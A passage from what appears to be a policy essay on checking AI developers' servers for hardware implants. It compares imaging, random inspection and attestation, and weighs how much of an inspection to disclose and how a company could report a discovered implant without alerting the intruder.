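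Imaging before use and random inspection by a laboratory work best together. Imaging covers every server but depends on the company's own procedure, which the laboratory can test by inspecting a smaller number of servers. Attestation adds a check that the owner can repeat every day, which neither physical method can offer.

A developer that rents its servers may be unable to make either of the strongest statements, because the cloud company owns the boards and decides who may open them. Harris and Harris found that data-centre operators typically take their security requirements from contracts with users, not from any common standard. A large developer could therefore ask for the right to random inspections when it negotiates a lease. Until it has that right, it should attribute any assurance to the cloud company.

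### What disclosure could cost

Publishing the details of an inspection could help an attacker. If a company announces that it checks boards with cameras, an attacker knows to bury the chip between the board's layers. Naming the server models and suppliers would help an attacker choose a factory to target, and announcing the next inspection would give an insider time to replace a tampered board.

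Most of the useful information is less sensitive. The number of servers and the date of a completed inspection reveal little beyond a rough idea of the cluster's size. Random selection still works when an attacker knows the sampling plan, as nuclear inspectors have shown, provided that nobody knows in advance which servers will be chosen. The inspection method is the hardest part to disclose safely. A company could name it in general terms, such as "X-ray imaging of all layers", and give the settings and the miss rate for each kind of implant only to a regulator or another trusted outsider. If it withheld the method completely, readers would have to take the conclusion on trust, as they do with the Gladstone report's redacted passages.

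Discovering an implant would create a different problem, because investigators might want to leave it in place and watch it, as US officials reportedly did with Supermicro's servers. A company that had published "none found" every three months would have to lie or alert the intruder by missing a quarter. It could avoid this by announcing a rule in advance, for example that it publishes each result a year after the inspection and reports any discovery to the government at once. The public would get older information, but a quarter without a statement would no longer reveal the discovery.
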